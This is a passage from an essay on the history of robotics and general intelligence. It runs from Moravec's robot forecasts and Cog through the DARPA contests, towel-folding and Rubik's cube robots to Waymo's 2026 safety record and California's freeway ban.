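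By this measure, a personal computer of 2003 matched the brain of a guppy and would have had to be 100,000 times as powerful to match a person's. That is about 17 doublings, for which Moravec allowed 20 to 30 years. He checked this estimate against evolution. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At the same pace, robots would cover the remaining 350 million years of evolution in about 35 years. This check has the usual weakness of treating evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty, and it also assumes that the robots of 2003 were as capable as guppies.

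### Lizard, mouse, monkey, human

Moravec expected robot sales to pay for further development. Robot vacuum cleaners would lead to cleaning robots with arms, then to larger machines that could tidy up, fetch things and mow lawns. Each new use would bring in money and show engineers what to improve. The result would be a "universal robot", which could do many chores with a different program for each and would come in four generations.

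| Generation | Computing power | Forecast in 2003 | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 10,000 MIPS | Perhaps by 2020 | Carries out programs for almost any simple chore |
| Mouse | 300,000 MIPS | Within about 30 years | Learns from success and failure |
| Monkey | 10 million MIPS | Within about 40 years | Rehearses actions in a simulation and learns by imitation |
| Human | 300 million MIPS | Within about 50 years | Reasons abstractly and generalises |

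The lizard generation would cope only with situations that its programs covered. A mouse-like robot would have several ways to do each step, such as gripping a cup from above or below. It would learn to prefer those that had earned a positive signal, for example for finishing quickly, over those that had led to a breakage. A monkey-like robot would simulate its house, its owner and itself. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, it could consult the simulation and reply that it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners.

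Moravec put reasoning last because he thought reasoning programs already existed and lacked only a connection with the world. A medical program of the time could outperform many doctors at diagnosis, but a person had to observe the patient and type in the symptoms. In a fourth-generation robot, the simulation would supply such descriptions and test the program's conclusions. The robot could make an abstract plan, try it in the simulation and discard it if, for example, a simulated cup broke. This is the period's most complete version of the claim that robotics was a route to general intelligence, because Moravec specified what each stage would contribute to the next.

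By 2020 a good desktop processor ran at several hundred thousand MIPS, more than Moravec had thought the mouse needed, but nobody could buy a universal robot, a machine the size of a person that could be loaded with one program for the washing-up and another for the laundry. Most robots in people's homes were vacuum cleaners. In June 2020 Boston Dynamics put a four-legged robot called Spot on general sale in the United States for $74,500. Customers used it mainly to carry cameras and other sensors around work sites, and it had no arm until the following year.

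Moravec's forecasts about simpler machines did better. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid to make a cart that would learn a route when a worker pushed it through a building once. In 2020 Seegrid was selling self-driving vehicles to factories and warehouses. In 2000 he had also forecast that before 2010 a robot vacuum cleaner would explore a house by itself, map it, and recharge and empty itself at a docking station. iRobot's first Roomba that did all of this went on sale in 2018.

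Slow computers had been a real obstacle, but faster ones were not enough. The comparison with animals may also have misled Moravec about which tasks were simple. A lizard can find its way around a garden very well but can't load a dishwasher, and it is unclear why a robot with a lizard's brainpower should be able to.

Moravec had repeatedly pushed back his date for this stage. In 1995, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he wrote that the growth in computing power during the 1990s should make reptile-like senses and movement possible. In April 2000 he thought the first universal robots might appear as soon as 2010. Three years later he gave the date as 2020.

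### What happened to Cog

Brooks and his group at MIT also started with a robot, but they were more interested in how a child develops than in products. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) wanted a system that could do many complex tasks in the real world, as people can, rather than master a single subject. They chose four themes for their work on the humanoid robot Cog: development (acquiring simple skills before harder ones), social interaction (learning from the people around it), embodiment (making use of its body) and integration (combining its senses and abilities).

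Brooks gave Cog a human shape for two reasons. He thought people would naturally treat such a robot as they treat each other, which would help it learn. He also believed that the form of our bodies shapes the concepts we think with, so a machine would need a similar body to think in a similar way. This is a strong version of the necessity claim, at least for humanlike intelligence.

Students taught Cog to turn a crank, move a saw back and forth, and look at faces. In one of the last experiments, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had it poke at objects on a table. In a still picture, a toy car can be hard to tell from a table of the same colour. When the robot's arm pushes the car, the patches of the image that start moving together belong to the car. The experiment shows how a body can help, since the robot produced the evidence it needed by moving the car. But later programs learned to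 separate objects from their backgrounds using labelled photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that a body is necessary.

The group stopped developing Cog in 2003, after about ten years, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. It had a collection of skills, many of them each the subject of one student's thesis, but its abilities were nowhere near those of a two-year-old. The project seems to have made less progress on integration than on its other themes. One laboratory's ten-year effort can't refute the route claim, but Cog didn't provide much evidence for it either.

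### Fast and slow forecasts at Stanford

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* traces the event to two 1999 books in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Moravec independently predicted that machines would surpass people intellectually during the coming century. Hofstadter invited nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain, so the speakers' agreement that intelligent machines would eventually exist is weak evidence of wider opinion. Much of the afternoon was about whether new technologies were too dangerous to develop. Kurzweil and Moravec expected rapid progress towards machine intelligence, while John Holland and John Koza expected slow progress.

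According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil pointed out that computing had grown exponentially through mechanical devices, vacuum tubes and transistors before the microchip existed. He therefore expected a new technology to take over when chips could shrink no further. He also expected scientists to solve the problem of what to program by scanning the human brain and copying its functions in electronics. According to an attendee's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), he expected that by 2050, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined.

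Moravec expected a similar pace but preferred robots to brain scans, and called robotics the underdog. Research robots with two-dimensional maps could travel along corridors for about a day before getting lost or stuck. He estimated that three-dimensional maps, which 1,000 MIPS had just made practical, would extend this to months. Ordinary factory workers could then give a robot new routes, and companies would no longer have to pay a specialist to install it. He expected the market to grow after that.

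Holland, who had invented genetic algorithms, a way to improve programs by imitating natural selection, replied that software had not progressed as fast as hardware. Each row and column added to a Go board multiplies the number of possible positions, so a small increase in a problem's difficulty can cancel years of growth in computing speed. He thought nobody had a good enough theory of intelligence to overcome this. He compared it to fusion power, which he thought had made little progress in fifty years, despite billions of dollars, because the theory was inadequate. He said that forecasts thirty years ahead had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them.

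Holland also said that the problems a lizard faces are much more complicated than chess or Go. Moravec would have agreed, but he saw this as a reason to work on the lizard's problems first, while Holland expected a long wait because of it.

Koza bred computer programs by a method similar to Holland's. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and called that many operations a "brain-second". According to Ceptual Institute, his experiments began to match human results, including circuit designs that people had already patented, when they used between one and three brain-seconds. One brain-second took about 12 days on a 1,000 MIPS computer, so he thought that evolving anything like a human mind would need vastly more computing power.

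Kurzweil's answer was that a program has to learn something only once, after which anyone can copy it. This is true, but that first round of learning still takes computation. As a rough illustration, twenty years of a person's life is about 630 million brain-seconds, or 6 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a 1,000-MIPS computer 20 million years. In 2020 OpenAI used about half as many operations to train its language model GPT-3. Koza was right that the obstacle was enormous, but it lasted only about two decades.

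The speakers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁴ operations a second (Moravec), 10¹⁵ (Koza) and 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, in his 1999 book). The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest, but at one doubling a year that is less than eight years of progress. The important disagreement was about software. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years and the computing power available for a given price about every year. Over thirty years, productivity would grow 32-fold and computing power about a billionfold. Even on Kurzweil's figures, software would limit progress unless brain scans supplied the design, and he accepted that hardware was necessary but not sufficient.

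Someone in the audience mentioned a robot that walked using only twelve transistors, while machines running many millions of instructions a second struggled to walk at all. Moravec replied that digital computers would probably be cheaper in the end, even if they had to be very complex. That may be right, but the example is still a problem for his calculation. If a different method can cut the computing a skill needs by that much, an estimate in MIPS applies to only one way of performing the skill.

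Holland was right that speed alone would not be enough for Go, since AlphaGo also needed new methods. His demand for a strong theory looks weaker now, because AlphaGo's developers had a good training method and a lot of computing power but no general theory of intelligence.

### Sloman's objection to embodiment

By the mid-2000s many robotics researchers took the necessity claim for granted. Developmental robotics, a new branch of the field, was based on the assumption that true intelligence requires a body, a physical or social environment and a long period of development. Aaron Sloman, who had himself worked on a European robot project called CoSy, argued in 2009 that this emphasis had held up progress.

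Sloman accepted that a robot that perceives and acts in the world must have a body, but called this a tautology. He complained that people combined it with false premises. One was that intelligence, or at least human intelligence, requires a particular type of body. People born without arms or legs can grow up with ordinary intelligence, which is good evidence against this. Another was that all thinking is about the interaction of the senses and movement, but people can also think about whether there is a largest prime number. He also rejected the idea that all thinking takes place in systems closely coupled to the senses and limbs, so that each continually affects the other, since someone lying still with closed eyes can plan next week's journey.

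Sloman's objection is stronger against some believers in embodiment than others. *Embodied AI as Science* distinguishes a moderate position, in which a body gives symbols their meaning but thought is still computation, from a radical one in which all thinking is bodily. A researcher who wants a robot only to connect the word "cup" with real cups can accept most of what Sloman said.

Sloman thought robotics had neglected several abilities, including learning about abstract features of the environment. A child learns, for example, that the edge of a door moves further than the part near the hinge, whether pushed with a hand or a foot. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) adds abilities that involve thinking about thoughts. In one example, a man believes that there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. To understand what he is doing,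 someone else has to represent his belief without sharing it. A robot gardener would need this ability to leave a corner unmown for the fairies without concluding that they exist. Sloman also wanted machines to monitor themselves, so that they could notice when none of their existing methods suited a task and construct a new one.

His ladder tests also appear in *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, where he proposed building a child-like robot. He wanted to pair physical tests with tests of understanding, such as asking the robot what would have happened if it had acted differently, and believed that no existing robot could pass them. He thought it better to start from a child aged two to five than from a newborn, because researchers who understood what an infant turns into could work backwards to what it must start with. Cog's builders had instead started with the early skills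 of an infant.

Sloman thought physical robots made progress on the neglected abilities too difficult, partly because researchers had to solve too many problems at once. Donald Michie had used nearly the same fact to defend robots in 1973, and they could both be right. Building a robot is a good way to discover that vision, planning and movement don't fit together, but a student who has to get all three working before testing a theory about beliefs may never get to test it.

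### How general intelligence got its own name

While roboticists argued about bodies, a small group of researchers complained that most of AI, with or without robots, had stopped trying to build general intelligence. They needed terms to distinguish general intelligence from what most of the field was building. *Post-Embodied AI* (Goertzel, 2004) credits Kurzweil with the term "narrow AI" for programs such as chess players. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but it did not catch on at the time. Around 2002, Shane Legg suggested the same phrase to his former colleague, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, as the title for a collection of essays. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, and an annual conference with that name began in 2008.

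The people who adopted the goal disagreed about what was missing. In a chapter for the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AI researchers had been looking for a single simple principle, as physicists do. He argued that general intelligence consists of many specialised parts that depend on each other, and arranged them in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Traditional programs lacked most of these. They might contain the statement that a cat is an animal, but "cat" was only a label connected to other labels. Yudkowsky thought concepts had to develop from something like senses, though these did not have to be human senses or belong to a robot. A machine could have a sense for computer code, for instance.

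Peter Voss, another contributor, defined general intelligence as the ability, in principle, to learn anything. He thought researchers should have been building programs that could acquire knowledge and skills, instead of putting these in themselves. In his view a machine needed some contact with the world, but not sharp senses or dexterity. He has called this the "Helen Hawking" theory, after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. Their examples show that a person can be highly intelligent with very limited senses or movement, but not that a mind can develop without a body, since Keller explored the world by touch and Hawking fell ill as an adult.

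Goertzel thought two things were missing: a program with the right overall structure, which he called a "proto-AGI", and a practical way to teach it. He thought a body was unnecessary in theory but would make teaching so much easier that it would be foolish to do without one. One of his examples was the word "in", for which Cyc had 14 definitions, none of which quite captured what people learn from thousands of experiences of things inside other things.

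He also thought an exclusive focus on bodies was counterproductive, because work with robots tended to get stuck on engineering and a machine could get some of its knowledge in other ways. His own system, Novamente, would combine conversation, databases and control of a simple body. In one test sentence, Ben gives Izabela a red ball. To work out that Izabela then has the ball, Novamente needed the rule that people have something after it is given to them. Cyc contained this rule, but in a logical form so unlike the sentence that connecting the two took a lot of inference. It was easier to tell Novamente the rule in plain English.

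Goertzel considered getting such rules from the internet instead, but he thought a program would already need common sense to understand the text it was meant to learn common sense from. To get around this, he proposed a database of common-sense statements in simple English. The problem was less of an obstacle than it seemed, since language models later learned to understand text and acquired common sense together, from very large amounts of text. He was too optimistic about vision. Eight years before the great advance in recognising objects, he wrote that current technology was enough to connect the word "apple" with the sight of apples.

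### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter thought the field also lacked a precise definition of what it was trying to build. In 2007, after collecting about 70 definitions of intelligence, they proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment could be a guessing game, a chess match or a kitchen. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

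Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum includes every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more.

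Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guessing game has a complexity of 10 bits, a small maze 15 bits, and chess 1,000 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024, 1/32,768 and about 10⁻³⁰¹. A program that plays perfect chess but scores zero elsewhere has a total of about 10⁻³⁰¹, while a modest learner that scores 0.5 in the guessing game and 0.2 in the maze has a total of about 0.0005. By this formula, Deep Blue is therefore very unintelligent, as Legg and Hutter intended.

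The measure also gives almost no weight to robotic skill. An unfamiliar kitchen takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so even perfect housework would add a negligible amount to the score. An agent needs channels for observations and actions, but these could carry text as easily as signals to motors. This is a strict version of the view that a dancing robot is not evidence of general intelligence. It may be too strict, since a machine that could keep house for strangers would have shown more intelligence than one that solves small mazes.

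Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness tested an approximation that used short random programs as the environments, and it ranked their learning agents in a sensible order. The choice of programming language is a deeper problem, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another, which changes the weight each environment gets. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unsuitable choice can make almost any agent look very intelligent or very stupid. The definition has still influenced later ones, mainly through its phrase about a wide range of environments.

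### Three tests and whether they need a body

Others proposed tests that people could understand without mathematics. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, who had helped build Shakey, proposed the employment test. The coffee test grew out of a 2007 remark by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Goertzel suggested the robot college student test in 2012.

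| Test | What the machine has to do | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | Yes |
| Robot college student | Enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree | Yes for attending in person and for laboratory work, no for most written work |
| Employment | Perform the jobs that people ordinarily do | Yes for physical jobs, no for many office jobs |

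A program with general intelligence but no body would fail the coffee test, however well it could explain how to make coffee. Chollet's classification of the test implies that a robot might pass it with household skill alone.

The college test is better at detecting general intelligence, because a student has to learn many subjects, and it would be hard to prepare a machine for every course and question in advance. But requiring the machine to be a robot adds little to this. If the same machine took the degree online, an observer would learn nearly as much about its ability to learn, though somewhat less about physical skills such as handling a test tube.

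Nilsson proposed a test that would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could perform acceptably, so a program without a body could score well but not pass fully. Its score would depend on whether one counted job titles or workers. If office work made up half of all job titles but employed only a third of workers, a program that could do all of it would score 50% by job titles and 33% by workers.

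Many narrow machines could also raise the score together, with one program for accounts, another for translation and a robot for each physical trade. Nilsson saw this danger and argued against building a special system for each job. He wanted machines with a broad set of basic abilities that people could teach to do any of the jobs, much as an employer trains a new worker.

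## 2004 onward: robot contests, driverless cars and robot hands

Nilsson had hoped for machines that could learn any job, but the best-known robots of the next fifteen years each did one, such as crossing a desert, folding a towel or turning a Rubik's cube. Their builders published enough detail to show how well each skill carried over to changed conditions.

### Two races across the desert

In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started on 13 March, and the best covered 7.3 miles, according to *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* (Thrun, 2006). DARPA held the race again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles and for $2 million, and five of the 23 starters finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen that Sebastian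 Thrun's team at Stanford had fitted with sensors and computers, won in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes.

In *Stanley* (2006), Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues measured their progress by the average distance the car drove before a person had to take over. That distance was about 1 mile in December 2004 and about 20 miles by July 2005. The car drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a serious failure.

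DARPA had removed several difficulties. Two hours before the start, it gave each team a file of 2,935 points marking the route, with the corridor width and speed limit for each stretch, so no vehicle had to find its own way to the finish. Vehicles also did not have to deal with moving traffic, because when one robot caught up with another, officials stopped the slower one and the faster one could steer around it as it would any stationary obstacle.

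The route file was still not enough to finish the race. In the narrowest mountain pass, Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line. The team suspected that keeping to the centre line would have been fatal in many places.

### How Stanley recognised drivable ground

Five lasers on Stanley's roof scanned the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby points differed too much in height, for example by more than 15 centimetres. A small error in the car's estimate of its own tilt could create false obstacles. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree shifts the measured height by about 26 centimetres, so two scans of a flat road could differ enough for the software to mark an obstacle. In one test, it marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles.

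The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between the two measurements, so they made the software allow for more error as that time increased. To set the allowances, they had a person drive the car over clear ground. The software treated the strip under the car as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles, and adjusted its settings to match. These labels were crude, since much of the ground at the sides was also flat, but they took almost no effort to collect. The share of drivable ground that the software wrongly marked as obstacles fell to 0.002%.

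The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for 25 miles an hour. The team thought Stanley would need to reach 35. A camera could see 70 metres, but the look of a desert road changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens, so a fixed description of "road" would soon be wrong. Stanley therefore learned the road's appearance as it drove:

1. The lasers found a patch of safe ground 10 to 20 metres ahead.
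2. The software located the same patch in the camera's picture and summarised its colours as a few clusters, such as pale gravel and dark gravel.
3. It marked more distant parts of the picture as drivable if their colours were close to one of the clusters and they connected to the safe patch.
4. With each new picture, it adjusted the clusters, added new ones when the surface changed and dropped those with the fewest examples.

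When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass at the qualifying event, the camera software adapted in less than a second. Until then it had classed the grass as undrivable, which is why the team let the camera control the car's speed but not its steering. If the camera detected less than 40 metres of clear road ahead, Stanley slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on its lasers. The team calculated that without the camera Stanley would have finished about 11 minutes later, and might have lost to a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University.

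Stanley learned during the race, but only which colours currently indicated flat ground. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that it could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. Its success also depended on most rocks and fence posts being at the sides of desert roads. Stanley avoided most obstacles without having to detect them by keeping to the middle of the road, which would cause a head-on collision on a city street.

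### The city course of 2007

DARPA tested city driving on 3 November 2007, at a disused air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless cars had to complete about 60 miles of driving tasks in under six hours, obeying traffic law while sharing the roads with each other and with professional drivers. Six finished, and Boss, from Carnegie Mellon, won at an average of about 14 miles an hour. Stanford came second. Cars from MIT and Cornell University collided at low speed.

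Stanford built a new car, Junior, instead of entering Stanley. Junior had a spinning laser that scanned in every direction and software for tracking other vehicles. The team's experience in the desert carried over much better than Stanley's driving skill did. DARPA also simplified the new course by supplying a digital map of the roads and leaving out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

### Fifty towels out of fifty

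Towels are difficult for robots because they have no fixed shape. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot called the PR2 to pick a towel from a pile, find two neighbouring corners, and fold it on a table. Standard factory methods could already fold a towel from a known position. Maitin-Shepard explains in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) that the difficulty was getting a crumpled towel into a known position.

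The robot held the towel up, turned it, and compared pictures from two cameras to work out the towel's three-dimensional shape. The program looked for the geometry of a corner, so colour and pattern did not matter. The robot succeeded with all 50 towels in the test, none of which it had handled before. This is strong evidence of reliability, but a robot that failed 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding with all 50.

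East Bay Express' *Meet UC Berkeley's Robo-Maid* reports that each towel took 25 minutes. Comparing pictures was the slow part. According to *Laundry duty getting you down?* (2011), a Berkeley press release, finding a single corner could take about five minutes.

The towels in the test varied in size, colour and material, but the pile contained only towels. *Bringing Clothing into Desired Configurations with Limited Perception* (Cusumano-Towner, Singh and colleagues, 2011) describes a different method that the same laboratory devised for other clothes. The robot holds up the garment with one gripper, grasps the lowest point with the other, lets go with the first, and repeats this. With a pair of trousers, it soon ends up holding the hem of one leg. It then measures how far the garment hangs, stretches it between both grippers, and compares its outline with simulations of the garments it might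 be. The team tested this successfully on seven items of clothing.

The towel skill extended to towels of any colour, but Berkeley's engineers needed a new idea for trousers. Foresight Institute's *AI*, an essay written when the PR2 was new, suggests why this might keep happening. It argues that programmers could almost write any specific skill that a typical person can learn, but that intelligence also includes choosing the right skill, planning with it and learning new ones. The essay predicted usable robots within a decade and skilful ones a decade later. Robots run by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn images and an instruction into movements, have since folded several kinds of garment with one program.

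### Rescue robots and their operators

After the Fukushima accident, Minsky asked why there were no robots to send into the reactors. DARPA organised a contest for machines that could do such work. At the finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour for eight tasks, which included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and using a power tool. Teams knew all but one of the tasks in advance. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) reports that three teams scored full marks. KAIST, from South Korea, won in 44 minutes. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, so it avoided much of the walking.

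Most of the roughly two dozen robots did much worse. *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) describes some of the world's most advanced rescue robots failing to get past a doorknob. Several robots fell and could not continue, and one fell while getting out of its vehicle and leaked hydraulic fluid, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

Even the successful runs are hard to interpret as evidence about machines, because people guided the robots remotely. DARPA deliberately made the radio link slow and unreliable to see how people and robots would work together in a disaster, as stowie points out in *Why So Many Robots Struggled With the DARPA Challenge*. The poor link gave teams a reason to automate more, but human judgement still mattered a great deal. Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018), in *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge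 finals*, concluded that reducing the operators' errors was the most cost-effective way to improve the robots' performance. Their own team designed its robot to stop when it detected a possible disaster and let a person decide what to do.

### Training a hand in randomised simulation

In 2019 OpenAI used a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The researchers used only simulation to train the neural network that controlled the hand, because learning on a real hand would have taken too long (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). The network learned by trial and error, gaining points when it completed a step and losing them when it dropped the cube. Over several months, it accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

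A network trained this way may learn the quirks of the simulator. No simulation gets friction or the stretch of a tendon exactly right, and a network that relies on the wrong values will fail on a real hand. To prevent this, OpenAI varied the simulation. Training began in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. The program then chose a quantity, such as the size of the cube, and tested the network at the edge of that quantity's current range. It widened the range if the network did well and narrowed it if the network did badly. By the end, the cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across, and gravity from about 60% to 140% of its normal strength.

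The simulations varied gravity, though nobody expected it to change in the laboratory. A network that can handle so many different simulated worlds has to identify which one it is in, and the real world then becomes one more variation. The network's memory let it do this. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds each.

Randomisation was just as important for the separate network that found the cube in camera images. When trained without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on average in real pictures. Randomisation cut the error in real pictures to about 8 degrees.

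The main test was one fixed sequence of 43 steps, each of which turned a face of the cube or flipped the whole cube. The hand made ten attempts under each condition.

| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Reached 22 steps | Reached 43 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, with ranges chosen by people | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Two weeks, with ranges that widened automatically | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
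| Several months, with ranges that widened automatically | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same network as in the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Long sequences are hard because small risks of failure add up. A hand that completed each step 96% of the time would complete all 43 only about 17% of the time. The test was also close to the hardest possible, since almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer turns.

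Ordinary software supplied the list of moves for solving the puzzle, and Akkaya and colleagues stated plainly that their problem was sensing and control. Someone who saw only the video could easily credit the network with working out the solution, the part that people find intellectually difficult.

The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The network had not trained for any of this but still managed several turns and flips each time, although the team did not measure how much worse it did. A less deliberate test showed a clearer drop in performance. A network from OpenAI's previous project, which turned a plain block to match a target, had averaged 18.8 successes in a row, but it averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings.

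Randomised training therefore made the skill much less sensitive to changes in physical conditions but did not extend it to new tasks. OpenAI trained separate networks for the block and the cube.

### Forecasts of driverless cars

Google began its driverless-car project in 2009 and recruited leaders from the teams that had won the 2005 and 2007 DARPA contests. Within a few years, companies were announcing dates for the release of driverless cars.

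| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Google's successor company, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several affordable self-driving models on sale by 2020 | None by 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in taxi fleets by 2021 | Ford's driverless-car venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
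| 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | They provided very few in 2021 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk of Tesla | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020. A small service began in 2025 with an employee in each car |

Brin's forecast was the most accurate of these, about three years too early, counting service in a small area. Forecasts of scale were much less accurate. In 2018 Waymo said its planned fleet of up to 20,000 electric Jaguars could serve a million trips a day, but in November 2026 the company was serving just over half a million trips a week.

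All of the forecasters had a commercial reason for optimism, but success also looked closer than it was because human drivers crash so rarely. In the areas where Waymo operates, they have about 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. Stanley's 418 miles without a failure were impressive for a race, but they were almost no evidence that a car could match that rate. Crashes with serious injuries are rarer still, at about 0.21 per million miles. A company whose cars had never had one would need about 14 million miles of driving to be 95% confident that they had fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. Passengers can therefore find that a car drives very well years before its makers can know that it is safe enough.

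### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo has passed that threshold many times over. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the human rate. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% below that of human drivers.

These are the company's own calculations, and they involve some judgement. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, for example, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, found a smaller advantage. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) puts it at 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, though in Austin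 the cars did worse than people. The two studies count different types of crash, so their percentages can differ. It seems very likely that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets they serve.

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where the company began offering rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". By then, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025), Waymo had carried employees on freeways for more than a year, staged rare events on private tracks, including cars flipping over, and trained its software on thousands of artificial scenarios.

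On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for roadworks near San Francisco. The company paused its freeway service and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles for a software update. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Freeway rides resumed from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered another closure, on US Route 101. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

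California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The state will lift the ban when the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

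### Why a safe fleet still meets situations it cannot handle

The ban is consistent with the safety figures, which count crashes on city streets. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incidents, and driving at speed past road workers does not affect a crash rate unless it causes a crash.

The size of the fleet also matters. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the cars drove roughly 50 million miles in the next three months. If a strange situation arises once in a million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years on average, while Waymo's fleet would meet it about four times a week.

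People usually handle a strange situation with common sense. A driver who has never seen patrol cars weave across a freeway to hold traffic back can still work out that the officers want everyone to stay behind them. Waymo has relied heavily on finding unusual situations in advance and preparing its software for them, much as OpenAI widened its simulations. This works very well for situations similar to those Waymo has prepared for. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists several situations that still caused trouble, including flooded streets, stopped school buses, a power cut in San Francisco and a fireworks display.

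Cars with the same software also tend to make the same mistake, which is probably why seven of them entered the closed lanes in May. Human drivers normally make their errors independently. One correction to shared software can improve every car overnight, but the November incidents showed that the correction after May had not covered enough cases.

A lack of common sense may not explain all of this. If a car recognises the cones but gives too much weight to another hazard, the fault lies in how it ranks hazards, and better training might fix that. People drive into roadworks too, and neither California's statement nor Waymo's figures compare how often people and Waymo's cars do so. The ban is therefore weak evidence that the cars are worse than people at roadworks, though it is good evidence that they repeated a dangerous error after a supposed repair.

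Waymo's record also counts against the idea that safe city driving required general intelligence. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars were carrying passengers in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. Those cars handled a far wider range of conditions than Stanley, the towel robot or OpenAI's hand did, after Google and Waymo had spent about 17 years on work devoted only to driving.

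## 2012 onward: counting the failed forecasts

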